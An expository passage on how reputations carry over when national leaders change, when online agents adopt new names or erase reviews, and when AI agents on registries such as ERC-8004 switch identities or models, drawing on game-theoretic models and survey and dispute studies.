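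## Whether reputations survive a change of national leader

Presidents and prime ministers cannot sell their country's reputation when they leave office, just as a salaried manager cannot sell a firm's. Observers can hardly miss a change of national leader, whereas a firm's customers may never learn of a new owner. With v = 1 in the formula θ = 1 − v(1 − s), the inherited share θ equals s, the trust that observers keep when they know about the change. Political scientists have mostly studied whether leaders inherit reputations for resolve, meaning a government's willingness to risk war rather than back down.

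### States, leaders or whoever decides

The traditional view is that a reputation for resolve belongs to the state. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned that Britain would not fight for them because it had eventually made deals over Suez in 1956 and later over Rhodesia. He treated Britain's record as continuous, even though the country had changed prime minister seven times since Suez. Britain responded to the invasion by sending a fleet.

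Others think the reputation belongs to the leader and disappears when the leader goes. If they are right, a country that has backed down could restore its standing by choosing a new leader. When the Soviet government began to denounce Stalin after his death, American officials wondered whether it hoped to gain respectability abroad by breaking with the past.

Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018), in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, argue that reputations attach to whoever has influence over the decision. A country's conduct in a crisis is evidence about a dictator who decides alone, but if a party, a parliament or senior officials decide, it is evidence about people and institutions that will remain under the next leader. Whether a reputation survives can therefore differ between issues in the same country, since democratic leaders usually have more control over national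 security than over monetary policy. One leader's conduct is also evidence about the next if the two are similar, for example because they come from the same schools and party, even where each decides alone.

These views imply that a new leader inherits different shares of the predecessor's reputation. The share is 100% if reputations belong to states and zero if they belong to leaders. Under the influence theory, it falls as leaders' control increases. Most researchers have assumed that reputations belong to states. Of 42 prominent works that Renshon and colleagues examined, 69% attributed the reputation to the country and 21% to the leader.

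### Two survey experiments

Renshon and colleagues tested the influence theory on Americans recruited through Amazon's online labour market. In the first experiment, 1,804 people read about a territorial dispute between "Country A" and "Country B". The researchers randomly varied whether Country A had stood firm or backed down in its last two crises with B, whether it had done so under its current leader or the previous one, and whether its leader had "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy. Participants then estimated how likely A was to back down this time.

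In the second experiment, 3,177 people read a detailed story, adapted from a war game, about a confrontation between the United States and Iran. The sentence on the Iranian leader's influence made up only about 5% of the text, so participants could easily have overlooked it.

Past conduct mattered a great deal in both cases. Participants thought that Country A had an 80% chance of standing firm if it had done so before and a 35% chance if it had backed down, a difference of 45 percentage points. For Iran the figures were 66% and 32%, a difference of 34 points. The table, calculated from the regression results, shows how this difference depended on whether the leader had changed. The last column estimates the inherited share by dividing the effect under a new leader by the effect under the same leader.

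| | Effect of past conduct, new leader | Effect of past conduct, same leader | Inherited share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Country A, leader has little control** | 39 points | 55 points | 70% |
| **Country A, leader has complete control** | 28 | 52 | 54% |
| **Iran, leader has little control** | 31 | 36 | 87% |
| **Iran, leader has complete control** | 29 | 39 | 74% |

(The article's text gives a country effect of 38 points for Iran, averaged over both levels of control, but its regression table implies about 30.)

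More than half of the reputation survived the change of leader in every row. Less of it survived when the leader had complete control, as the influence theory predicts. Keeping the same leader added 16 points to the effect of Country A's past conduct when the leader had little control and 24 points when the leader had complete control. For Iran, the corresponding increases were about 5 and 10 points.

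The results were less extreme than the simplest version of the theory predicts. Under that version, replacing a leader who has no say should make no difference, and the past conduct of a leader who decides everything should reveal nothing about the next one. Participants held the past against leaders who supposedly had very little control, but replacing such a leader still made some difference. They also judged countries with all-powerful leaders largely by what earlier leaders had done. They may have doubted that any leader's control is complete, or expected a country's leaders to resemble each other.

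### Two centuries of disputes

The political scientists Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo looked for the same effect in the behaviour of governments. Their 2015 study used data on 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats of force to wars. They coded a country as having a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and treated that reputation as fading over ten years.

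A country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. This held after controlling for military strength, alliances and the country's number of recent disputes. Countries that had taken no part in the original dispute were also more likely to challenge a country that had yielded, but only by about 60%. A country without a military victory in the past ten years was 50% more likely to be challenged than one that had won the year before.

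Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo then separated cases in which the leader who had yielded was still in power from cases in which that leader had left. The two had statistically indistinguishable effects on the risk of a new challenge, but this does not prove that the effects are equal. Yielding is rare, so there could easily be too few cases to distinguish full inheritance from an inherited share of 70 or 80%, like those in most rows of the table above. The result is still evidence against the idea that a new leader inherits none of the predecessor's reputation.

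The finding also answers an older objection from Daryl Press, who found that when governments discussed their opponents during crises, they talked about military power and interests, not past behaviour. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that past behaviour matters earlier, when governments form a view of what their opponents care about. Argentina's foreign minister drew his lesson from Suez before the invasion, so a historian who read only the papers from the crisis would have missed it.

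Dispute data cannot show why a country faces new challenges. Suppose a country yields to a rival because it depends on the rival for gas. It will still depend on that gas under its next leader, and the rival may press it again for that reason alone. A bad reputation would then appear to survive the change of leader even if nobody had judged the country by its record. Controls for military strength do not account for this kind of weakness.

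Much of reputation's effect also does not appear in the data. Wu and Wolford (2018), in *Leaders, States, and Reputations*, point out that leaders who expect to lose their reputation by backing down will avoid situations in which they would have to. The cases in the data are therefore disproportionately those in which backing down did little harm.

The experiments avoid both problems because they randomly assigned the history each participant read. They show that people draw conclusions from a country's past and adjust them for the leader's influence. They cannot show how strongly governments act on such conclusions, because participants read a summary of the relevant facts, had no other sources and lost nothing if they guessed wrong. Renshon and colleagues are more confident in the direction of their effects than in the size. The inherited shares in the table are therefore best read as evidence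 that a substantial part of a country's reputation survives a change of leader, and that less of it survives when leaders are powerful.

### How a new leader builds a separate record

In the survey experiments in Danielle Lupton's *Reputation for Resolve* (2020), the state's past conduct shaped participants' first impressions of a new leader, but what the leader said and did then mattered a great deal, whatever the predecessor's reputation. Once participants had formed an impression of the leader, it was hard to change. Inherited reputation therefore matters most on a leader's first day and less as observers learn more about the leader.

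Lupton's historical example is how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev judged two American presidents. Dwight Eisenhower quickly earned a reputation for resolve, but his successor, John F. Kennedy, did not benefit from it for long. Kennedy talked tough in the election campaign and then wavered during the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, three months into his presidency. Khrushchev saw him as weak until the missile crisis a year and a half later.

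The experiments' results are harder to interpret because participants could choose what to read. Kathleen Powers notes in *Roundtable Review 14-12* (Debs, Blankenship and colleagues, 2023), a published discussion of the book, that nearly 87% of participants looked at the leader's statements in the first stage, but only 60% looked at the leader's behaviour in the second and 45% in the third. The measured effect of behaviour therefore applies only to participants who chose to check it. The rest kept their first impression, as busy governments may also do.

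The same discussion considers how leaders' reputations can become their country's. Brian Blankenship suggests that if a country keeps producing leaders who back down, observers may conclude that its public does not want to fight. Lupton suspects that a leader's reputation becomes the state's sooner in personal dictatorships. This seems to conflict with the influence theory, which predicts that a dictator's reputation is the most likely to disappear with the dictator. Lupton's suggestion is untested, whereas the influence theory has some experimental support.

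#### Evidence from home

Observers can learn about a new leader from domestic decisions, before any international crisis. In August 1981 Ronald Reagan fired 11,345 striking air traffic controllers, and his national security adviser called the firings the president's first foreign policy decision. An aide to the Speaker of the House reported that Soviet officials were impressed.

Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2022), in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, tested whether such decisions matter. They showed 1,878 participants several profiles of possible leaders of a fictional country, each with a random mix of past choices, and asked whether the leader would send the navy to confront an American blockade. The table shows how much each choice raised the chance that a participant expected the leader to send the navy, compared with the more cautious alternative.

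| Leader's past choice | Increase |
|---|---|
| **Fought in an earlier international crisis** | 26 points |
| **Used force against protesters** | 24 |
| **Took power in a coup** | 11 |
| **Refused to compromise on a domestic policy** | 7 |
| **Gave a mildly controversial speech** | about 2 |

Cracking down on protesters was as informative as fighting abroad, although it is less like an international crisis. Goldfien and colleagues explain this by what the leader has at stake. A leader in an international crisis may fight only to impress future opponents, but one who might lose power to protesters is unlikely to be thinking about foreign audiences, so the response reveals more about the leader's real character. In a smaller follow-up with 486 people and a scenario about China, domestic choices again mattered, but less than fighting in a past crisis.

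Domestic choices are also much more frequent. Since the Second World War, the average country has faced an international crisis once every 11 years, while the average leader must decide how to respond to a protest every 1.4 years. New leaders may therefore replace much of the reputation they inherit before their first international crisis.

### The turnover trap

*The Turnover Trap* (Wolford, 2007) models what happens when successive leaders differ in their resolve and only the leaders themselves know how resolute they are. New leaders have reason to act tougher than they are so that rivals will leave them alone later, while rivals have reason to test them in case they are weak.

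A two-round version of the chain-store game, which Renshon and colleagues use to derive their theory, shows how this leads to conflict. In each round, a rival can demand a concession. The rival gains 1 if the leader backs down and loses 1 if the leader resists. The leader gets 2 if the rival makes no demand, 0 for backing down and −1 for resisting. A resolute leader always resists, while an ordinary leader would resist only to discourage the next demand.

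Suppose rivals think that a new leader is 20% likely to be resolute, and the leader's discount factor is 0.9.

1. If there were only one round, ordinary leaders would always back down. The rival would make its demand and meet resistance 20% of the time.
2. With a second round to come, an ordinary leader bluffs 25% of the time in equilibrium. The rival now meets resistance 40% of the time, and half of that resistance is bluff. It still makes the demand, because it expects to succeed more often than not.
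3. In the second round, a leader who resisted faces another demand only 44% of the time, and ordinary leaders no longer have any reason to bluff. The chance of conflict falls to about 9%.

The wish to build a reputation thus doubles the risk of conflict at the start of a leader's tenure. The risk goes back up to 40% when another new leader takes over. Neither side wants a fight, but Amanda Licht, who has studied the trap with Wolford, told Binghamton University that a rival risks one because forcing concessions from a weak newcomer is so tempting.

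In *Same as the Old Boss?*, Wu, Licht and Wolford (2021) argue that the trap follows a change of leader only when there is serious doubt about the new leader's resolve and an expectation of further dealings. In their study of pairs of rival states from 1918 to 2007, the risk that a dispute would escalate fell over the new leader's time in office after only two kinds of succession. These were successions in democracies where the new leader had no ties to the predecessor's supporters, and in autocracies where the new leader had inherited those supporters.

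The contrast between regimes makes sense if democratic leaders are usually too predictable to gain much from building a reputation, and autocrats are usually too insecure in office. Democratic leaders from the predecessor's own camp are fairly predictable, so rivals are unsure only about outsiders. Autocrats may be hard to predict whatever their background, but those who inherit a ruling coalition are more likely to last long enough for a reputation to be worth fighting for.

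Wu and Wolford had earlier examined changes of leader alongside changes in political institutions. After either change, disputes were at first especially likely to escalate to force, and the risk then declined if the states could expect more disputes. The results suggest that rivals have something to learn about both leaders and institutions. A new leader under the same institutions should not have had this effect if reputations belonged entirely to states, and new institutions should have mattered only by bringing in new people if reputations belonged entirely to leaders.

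This is compatible with Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's finding that a bad record outlasts the leader who earned it. A country's record can make rivals more inclined to challenge it while leaving them unsure how a new leader will respond. But reputation may not be the only reason for conflict early in a leader's tenure. *Leadership Turnover, Domestic Constraints, and International Conflict* (2026), which draws on evidence from ancient China, attributes the link between new leaders and conflict to the constraints these leaders face at home. A drop in escalation over a leader's tenure could reflect a firmer grip on power as well as a more established reputation.

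### Punishing the leader instead of the country

In crises, observers carry a country's reputation over to a new leader because they think it helps them predict what that leader will do. Countries that want to cooperate can decide in advance to let a bad reputation end with the leader who earned it. *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (McGillivray and Smith, 2000) analyses a version of the trigger strategy that does this. If a leader cheats, other countries refuse to cooperate until that leader leaves office, then resume cooperation with the successor.

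Suppose two countries play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for cheating and 5 for cheating a cooperator), where the ordinary trigger strategy requires a discount factor of at least 1/2. Now suppose that the leader also gains w from each round in office. If the leader cheats, the citizens choose a new leader, and cooperation resumes. The old leader has gained 2 once and still benefits from cooperation as a citizen, but loses w in every later round. Honesty is worthwhile when

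wδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, that is, when δ ≥ 2/(2 + w).

The strategy gives the leader an incentive to cooperate by making replacement the punishment for cheating. If office is worth 8 a round, a discount factor of 0.2 is enough, so even a very impatient leader will cooperate. The leader needs a discount factor of 0.67 if office is worth only 1, and punishing the whole country would then deter cheating better.

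The punishment works only if the citizens are willing to remove the leader. If they do, they get 3 instead of 1 in every later round, which is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today, or 18 at a discount factor of 0.9. They will replace a cheating leader if they lose less than 18 by doing it. In a democracy, removal may take no more than an election. In a dictatorship it may take a civil war, in which case the leader stays and the punishment continues. McGillivray and Smith conclude that leaders who are easy to remove make more trustworthy partners, and that quarrels with dictators should last until the dictators die or lose power.

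Punishing a leader rather than the whole country also limits the harm from false alarms, because a wrongly accused country can restore cooperation by replacing its leader. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* (McGillivray and Smith, 2005) extends the analysis to conditions where such false alarms occur, and to countries that choose how much to cooperate.

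#### Does this happen in practice?

In Jordan, for example, King Hussein refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, and the Gulf states cut their economic ties with the country. When Hussein died in February 1999, they quickly offered money and trade to his son and successor, Abdullah, though there was little sign that Jordanian policy would change. If the Gulf states had been basing their treatment of Jordan on how they expected it to behave, they had little reason to change course. It looks more as if they had been punishing Hussein himself and stopped when he died.

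The threat must come before the offence to deter anyone. During the Kosovo war of 1999, President Clinton said that the United States had no quarrel with the Serbian people, only with their leaders. *Personalizing Crises* (1999) argues that this came too late, because Slobodan Milošević could not take the threat into account when deciding what to do in Kosovo if nobody had made it explicit. After he had acted, the policy could only keep Yugoslavia isolated while he stayed in power.

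Trade data fit the distinction between democracies and dictatorships. McGillivray and Smith (2004), in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States*, found that trade hardly changes when a democracy gets a new leader but declines when an autocracy does. The influence theory would also predict this, because much of the existing relationship with an autocracy, good or bad, depends on one person, and partners have to start again with the successor.

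Mehrl (2025), in *Arming the new Sheriff in Town*, found no evidence in worldwide data on arms orders that countries order fewer weapons from their previous suppliers after a change of leader. Mehrl tested this with several methods, having expected a drop because new leaders bring uncertainty and often change foreign policy. One possible explanation is that an air force with one supplier's planes needs that supplier's parts and training whoever is in office.

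### Debts that outlive a government

Most of this research is about resolve. Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020), in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, criticise it for neglecting other kinds of reputation. Government debt is a useful comparison because the law also covers whether a new government must repay what an old one borrowed. A state normally remains bound by its debts even after a revolution.

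If debts ended with the ruler who took them on, borrowing would be expensive. Suppose lenders want an average return of 5% and there is a 20% chance that the ruler will fall within the year. They would have to charge 31% interest, since they would be repaid only four times in five. Democracies would pay high rates too, because they replace their leaders often. If the yearly chance of a new leader were 25%, the rate would be 40%.

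The legal obligation does not guarantee payment, so lenders also look at the borrower's record. Michael Tomz's *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), a study of three centuries of government borrowing, argues that investors try to work out what type of borrower they face. Some governments repay even in hard times, some repay only in good times and some rarely repay at all. Lenders charge new borrowers more until they have proved themselves. Because a government's type can change, a revolution gives investors reason to reassess it, but the old record still counts until the new rulers have made their own.

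A country's debt can long outlast the government that incurred it. The Bolsheviks repudiated the tsar's foreign debts in 1918. In 1996, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and as Russia was returning to international bond markets, the Russian government agreed to pay France 400 million dollars to settle claims that included tsarist bonds.

When new governments inherit every debt, a dictator can borrow, spend the money on a palace or a secret police force, and leave the people who overthrow the regime to repay it. The lender has little reason to ask what the money is for. The jurist Alexander Sack proposed an exception in 1927, now known as the doctrine of odious debt. Successors don't owe a debt if a despotic government took it on against the interests of the population and the lender knew this.

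The American chief justice William Howard Taft had already made a similar distinction in a 1923 arbitration over Costa Rica. Federico Tinoco had seized power there in 1917 and fallen two years later, and the next government cancelled his contracts. Taft held that Tinoco's government had in general been able to bind the country. But he rejected a Canadian bank's claim for money it had paid out shortly before Tinoco fled, because the bank knew Tinoco would use it for personal purposes.

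Odious debt has the same timing problem as leader-specific punishment. If courts decide which loans were odious only after a dictator has fallen, they are too late to stop the lending, and lenders may charge honest governments more in case a court later rules those loans odious. The economists Seema Jayachandran and Michael Kremer therefore proposed in 2006 that an international body should declare a regime odious in advance. Successors could then refuse to repay loans made to that regime after the declaration without damaging their own reputation, so lenders would not make those loans. Other governments could still borrow based on their country's record.

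## Agents that can abandon a damaged identity

Whoever controls an AI agent may be able to close an account with bad reviews and open another within minutes, whereas a country can't escape its debts by changing its name. In most of the cases so far, replacement came with age or someone other than the wrongdoer decided on it, but here the wrongdoer chooses it to leave a bad record behind.

### Why newcomers pay for free names

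*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) asks how much cooperation can survive when anyone can take a new name for free. In its model, many players meet in random pairs each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace some of the players. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but not who is using it.

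If players can't change their names, they can sustain full cooperation by cheating only those who misbehaved in the previous round. If new names are free, that threat doesn't work, because a cheater can come back as a newcomer. The players could instead agree that a single offence by anyone ends cooperation for everyone, but then one malicious player, or one person who hits the wrong key, would end it.

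Making new names unattractive deters established players from cheating each other and starting again under a new name. Newcomers have to cooperate with established players even though those players sometimes cheat them. Suppose 10% of players leave each round, so that a player stays for ten rounds on average. Established players then need to cheat newcomers 58% of the time. A newcomer loses about 0.05 in its first round and earns about 1.06 in each later one, so starting again leaves a player about 1.11 worse off. An established player who cheats another gains 1 immediately but has a 90% chance of still being there to suffer that loss. The expected loss is therefore about 1, which is just enough to deter the cheating.

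Honest players end up with about 9.5 over their ten rounds instead of 10. They recover only half of their dues by cheating later newcomers, because a cheated newcomer loses 2 and the cheat gains 1. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does much better when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. Genuine newcomers therefore always lose some payoff, because other players cannot tell them from returning cheats.

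The loss is about half a point per player, however long the player stays. This is 0.5% of the payoff from full cooperation if players stay for 100 rounds on average, but 14% if they stay for four. Names that are easy to replace therefore do the most harm to agents that exist for only a few deals.

Dues take many forms. New buyers on eBay may have to wait for a cheque to clear before the seller sends the goods, and new sellers may have to accept lower prices. Friedman and Resnick also describe an online group for parents of premature babies. After an impostor deceived the group for months, it began to verify its members, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

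### When a good reputation makes theft worthwhile

In Friedman and Resnick's model, an agent always gains the same amount by cheating. But a well-regarded agent may be able to steal more than an unknown one, because clients entrust more to it. *Tempting the Agent* models this problem.

An agent's reputation in this model has two parts, each ranging from 0 to 1. The reputation level, F, reflects how good its ratings are. The maturity, M, reflects how much recent evidence supports them, so an agent with five perfect reviews has a high level but a low maturity. Together they determine v(F, M), the amount clients entrust to the agent. The numerical examples use v = √(FM), so excellent ratings attract little business without a track record.

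In each period the agent chooses between honest work and a one-time theft. If it works honestly, it earns a fee f on every unit entrusted to it and chooses how much effort to make. More effort lowers its current payoff but improves its later ratings. If it steals, it takes a share θ of what it holds, pays a fixed cost κ to start again, and moves to a restart state with a lower level and maturity. From there it can rebuild its reputation and may steal again. The temptation function, Δ(F, M), is the value of stealing now minus the value of working honestly, where both values include the agent's expected future earnings. The agent steals when Δ is positive.

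The function becomes simple if reputations change so slowly that an agent's business stays about the same. Honest work is then worth fv/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. If W is the value of a restarted account, the temptation is

Δ = [θ − f/(1 − δ)] × v − κ + δW.

Suppose an agent invests clients' money for a fee of 6% a year and could steal 70% of the money. Starting again under a new identity costs 5,000, and the new account attracts only 1,000 from clients. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, staying honest and stealing before starting again are worth the following.

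| Money entrusted to the agent | Honest work | Theft and restart |
|---|---|---|
| **20,000** | 12,000 | 9,540 |
| **44,600** | 26,760 | 26,760 |
| **100,000** | 60,000 | 65,540 |

The agent with 20,000 stays honest because it could not steal enough to make up for starting again. The agent with 100,000 steals, even though it has five times as much future income to lose. A better reputation increases the temptation to steal whenever θ is greater than f/(1 − δ), meaning the agent can steal more of each unit than its future fees on that unit are worth. Here it can steal 0.70 of each unit, and the future fees are worth 0.60.

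Patience reverses this. With a discount factor of 0.95, the fees on each unit are worth 1.20, so the agent with 100,000 gets 120,000 from honesty and 66,140 from theft. In this example, a better reputation makes agents more trustworthy if their discount factor is above 0.914 and less trustworthy below that. An agent that puts no value on its successors' earnings, and has the effective discount rate of 2.10 used earlier, would value a lifetime of honest fees at about 6,800 and the theft at 65,000.

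The simple formula is accurate only when reputations change slowly. When each period's evidence makes up 0.1% of a reputation, the formula predicts almost exactly which agents will steal in the full numerical solutions. As that weight rises to 20%, the formula becomes less accurate, and a better reputation begins to increase the temptation to steal for some agents and reduce it for others.

#### Keeping or dropping the damaged name

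The model also compares making an agent that steals start again under a new name and letting it carry on under the old one with worse ratings. A forced restart deters theft more, as long as the damaged account would still attract more business than a new one.

For example, suppose an agent has a level and a maturity of 0.9, and a theft counts as a single terrible review with a weight of 10%. Its level falls to 0.81, but its record is as long as before, so clients entrust only about 5% less to it. If it had to restart with a level and maturity of 0.01, it would lose 99% of its business. The proof in *Tempting the Agent* holds the value of future business fixed, but when the model is solved in full, an agent would still generally steal at fewer reputations if theft forced it to restart.

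The model imposes one outcome or the other on every thief, but a real thief could choose the better one, so this result doesn't contradict Friedman and Resnick, for whom fresh starts are the problem. If clients forgive easily, the thief will keep the old account, and if they don't, it will open a new one. Ratings alone can therefore never punish an agent more than starting again would. A platform has to make sure that a proven theft ruins an account, but this achieves little if new accounts are cheap and clients trust them.

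#### What a deposit adds

A platform can also require a deposit that the agent forfeits if it steals. Suppose the investing agent must lock up 10% of the money it holds, which costs it 3% of the deposit each year in lost returns. For the agent with 100,000, honest work is now worth 57,000 and theft 55,513, so the agent doesn't steal. A deposit of about 8% would be just enough to keep it honest. In the full numerical solutions, larger deposits generally reduce the range of reputations at which agents steal, and in one set of examples they eventually remove it.

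However, every thief in the model has to pay to start again. With these figures, a thief would be better off leaving for good, since a new account brings in much less than the 5,000 it costs. The deposit would have to be about 14% to deter an agent that plans to disappear with 70,000.

In the model, larger deposits also reduce honest agents' effort, because they make extra business less profitable. If the yearly cost of locking up money is greater than 1 − δ, a larger deposit can increase the temptation to steal for agents with the most business. In the simplified version, this never turns an honest agent into a thief, but the model rules out deposits so expensive that they use up the whole fee. Deposits that expensive could encourage the theft they are meant to prevent.

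### Sellers who erase their bad reviews

An agent may not need a new name if it can remove the bad entries from its record. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) mentions reports that many Amazon sellers bribe customers to delete negative reviews. It also cites a study in which 99.3% of eBay reviews were positive, although far more customers were dissatisfied and complained to customer service.

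In Pei's model, a seller meets a new customer each period. The seller supplies good or bad products, and the customer places a large or small order. The seller earns 1 from a large order of good products, 1 + g from a large order of bad products, and 0 from a small order of bad products. Honest sellers always supply good products and never erase entries from their record. Opportunistic sellers can erase the latest entry at a cost c, which is lower than g. Customers see the remaining entries, but not how many are missing or how long the seller has been in business.

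If nobody could erase anything, a patient opportunist would earn an average payoff of nearly 1 by imitating the honest type, as in Fudenberg and Levine's bound. When erasing is possible and sellers live long enough, an opportunist averages at most (1 − δ)c/δ in any equilibrium. With δ = 0.99 and c = 0.5, this limit is about 0.005, close to the minimum of 0. Honest sellers with the same payoffs do no better, because an opportunist could always copy them.

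The reason is a conflict between what motivates sellers and what convinces customers.

1. An opportunist can keep its present record by supplying bad products and erasing the evidence. It supplies good products only if one more good entry raises its future income enough, and income can't go on rising by that much for long. This limits how many good entries it will ever collect.
2. An old opportunist that has erased most of its history looks like a young honest seller. The longer sellers live, the fewer honest sellers are young, so the more suspicious a short record looks and the more entries customers want to see.

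Suppose 90% of sellers are honest and every opportunist keeps its record below ten entries. If sellers stay in business for 20 periods on average, about 40% of honest sellers have fewer than ten entries, so a seller with such a short record has a 78% chance of being honest. If sellers stay for 1,000 periods, only 1% of honest sellers have so few entries, and the chance falls to 8%.

Once sellers live long enough, customers want more good entries than an opportunist is willing to collect. In equilibrium, opportunists must then be willing to cheat openly at the start. Nobody trusts them after that, so they can expect to earn almost nothing. Sellers who build a long good record earn even more than 1, but so late that this adds little to the value of their business at the start.

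In the earlier formulas, a longer life always had the same effect as more patience, but in Pei's model, the value of sellers' reputation falls towards the minimum as their expected life grows, if their dislike of waiting stays the same. This result is a direct objection to the idea that long-lived agents gain most from a reputation.

The result holds only if erasing an entry costs less than supplying good products and customers do not see the seller's age or the gaps in its record. Customers must also doubt the seller's honesty at least slightly, and sellers must be long-lived relative to their patience. If sellers hardly mind waiting, opportunists can do well in some equilibria, provided honest sellers are common enough.

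Showing customers less of each record does not solve the problem. In an earlier draft, Pei let honest sellers commit to revealing only some of their entries, such as half, but this helps sellers only if honest ones are so common that customers would trust a seller they knew nothing about. Showing customers when each account opened looks more promising, since a ten-year-old account with five reviews would then stand out.

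The problem becomes worse when everybody can edit their records. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2024) studies players from two large groups who meet in random pairs and can delete any entry about their own conduct. If they live long enough, they almost never cooperate, however patient they are. With medium lifespans and suitable payoffs, some cooperation survives because players who have never cooperated do so when they meet players who have. Players who have cooperated before cheat everyone. This fails with long lifespans because nearly everyone has already cooperated, leaving too few newcomers to exploit. The result for long-lived players also holds in a version where they can add entries as well as delete them.

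In Friedman and Resnick's model, players can only discard their whole record. A longer life makes cooperation easier because players spread the same newcomer's dues over more rounds. A registry that lets agents start again may therefore do less damage than one that lets them delete selected entries from their records, at least among long-lived agents.

### What agent registries record

The best-known public registry for AI agents follows a standard called ERC-8004. It runs on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a shared ledger that anyone can read and no single company controls. According to Singh (2026), people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed the standard in August 2025. It defines three registries:

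- The identity registry gives each agent a token that shows which blockchain address controls it and links to a description of what it can do.
- The reputation registry lets clients post ratings and comments. The standard doesn't combine them into a score, so each marketplace can weigh them differently.
- The validation registry records independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who repeats the task or by a cryptographic proof. As Ethereum explains, the standard defines only the interface for these checks and leaves the method to others.

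A public ledger weakens some of Pei's assumptions, because customers can look up when an account first appeared and when each rating arrived. But a rating exists only if a client posts it, so if an agent pays an angry client to stay silent, customers can't tell from the ledger that a rating is missing.

*Tempting the Agent* distinguishes a protocol identity, which is a lasting entry in the registry, from an economic identity, which is someone who can suffer the consequences of the agent's actions. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* provides only the first. Anyone can abandon a token and register another, or run several agents that give each other good ratings. The tokens are also transferable, so an owner can sell an account together with its ratings. A developer in the *ERC-8004* discussion forum pointed out that the agent's signature doesn't cover its language model, so the model can change while the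 account stays the same.

Other standards fill some of the gaps. ERC-8183, proposed in February 2026, describes an escrow in which the client pays in advance and an evaluator decides whether the agent gets the money or the client gets a refund. This reduces how much an agent can steal, because it never receives the payment before doing the work. ERC-8126 adds several layers of verification and a risk score from 0 to 100.

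There is little data on actual use. RNWY's *ERC-8004*, a guide from a company that offers identities for agents, reports more than 24,000 registrations in the standard's first week on Ethereum's main network. The count shows interest in the standard but doesn't measure trade, and because registering is so easy, a few people could account for a large share of it.

*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 projects that combine AI agents with blockchains and found few that explicitly implement ERC-8004. Only two of the 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI and agents were final. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, also lists identity standards for agents among the missing infrastructure that other safeguards depend on.

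### Comparing the remedies

#### Entry costs

An entry fee replaces informal dues with a payment. Friedman and Resnick point out that nobody has to judge who misbehaved, and that the money isn't wasted if the platform shares it among existing members. But a fee deters poor cheats more than rich ones. Suppose players stay for ten rounds on average, and money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. In Friedman and Resnick's game, the fee would have to be about 111 to stop a rich player from cheating and returning. A poor player, who can expect to earn only 10 from the whole game, would not join.

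A fee for new identities also does not deter an agent that doesn't intend to return. It works best against repeated small frauds, because the cheat has to keep buying new names.

#### Limits on new accounts

The investing agent could expect little from a new account because clients would entrust only 1,000 to it. If they entrusted 50,000 to every newcomer, the agent would do best to steal the money and open a new account every year. That plan would be worth 335,000 to the agent entrusted with 100,000, compared with 60,000 for honest work.

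A platform can prevent this by capping what a new account may handle. The cap slows honest newcomers, much as dues do, and it fails if one person can open as many accounts as they like. With free registration, a hundred new accounts holding 1,000 each give a thief as much to steal as one account holding 100,000. If each account costs 5,000 to set up, stealing 700 from each loses money, so a cap and an entry cost work much better together than separately.

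#### Deposits

An honest agent gets a deposit back when it leaves, unlike a fee, and the deposit can grow with the amount at risk. Like the warrants described earlier, a deposit also deters cheating by an agent that is about to disappear. But somebody has to decide whether the agent cheated, which is why Friedman and Resnick preferred fees.

For some tasks, software can settle disputes. A developer in the *ERC-8004* forum describes a service in which an agent locks up collateral before it runs a computation for a client. Anyone may dispute the result. The two sides then narrow their disagreement to one step of the computation, which takes 11 rounds when there are 4 billion steps. A proof shows which side is right, and the loser forfeits its collateral. As with warrants, misconduct that is harder to check, such as poor advice, still needs a human judge or an evaluator that both sides trust.

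#### Verified principals

The most direct remedy is to tie each account to a person or company that can't easily be replaced. The account can still be anonymous. Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, where an intermediary gives each person only one name in each market without learning which name it is.

Friedman and Resnick use an envelope to explain how you can prove that a name is the only one you have without revealing who you are. You write your new name on a sheet of paper, seal it in an envelope with carbon paper and sign the outside. An intermediary checks your signature, confirms that you have not asked before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet inside. Encryption can do the same electronically. In their model, these names restore almost full cooperation without shutting out the poor,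 because players refuse to trust anyone who uses an ordinary name.

For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to the principal and cover all of its agents in a market. Otherwise a principal could discard an agent with a bad record and send another. Companies are harder to hold to one name than people are, because someone who can easily set up a new company can get another "lifetime" name for it.

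Even with a perfect anonymous certificate, an agent that steals can lose only its future business. In the investment example, a lifetime ban costs the agent with 100,000 its 60,000 in fees, less than the 70,000 it can steal. Without a deposit, that agent will be deterred only if the victims can identify its principal and recover the money. The threat of a ban would usually be enough for small, frequent dealings, where each theft gains little compared with years of future fees.

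## Who keeps the record when an AI model is replaced

An agent that opens a new account leaves its record behind, but after a model update, an account can keep its ratings while a different model makes the decisions. Suppose a wholesaler has used one purchasing agent for a year and its suppliers have learned to trust the agent. The developer then replaces the model. The account, the wholesaler and the developer stay the same, so how far the suppliers should still trust the agent depends on how much of its good conduct was due to what stayed the same rather than to the old model.

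### What the model, the developer and the principal each keep

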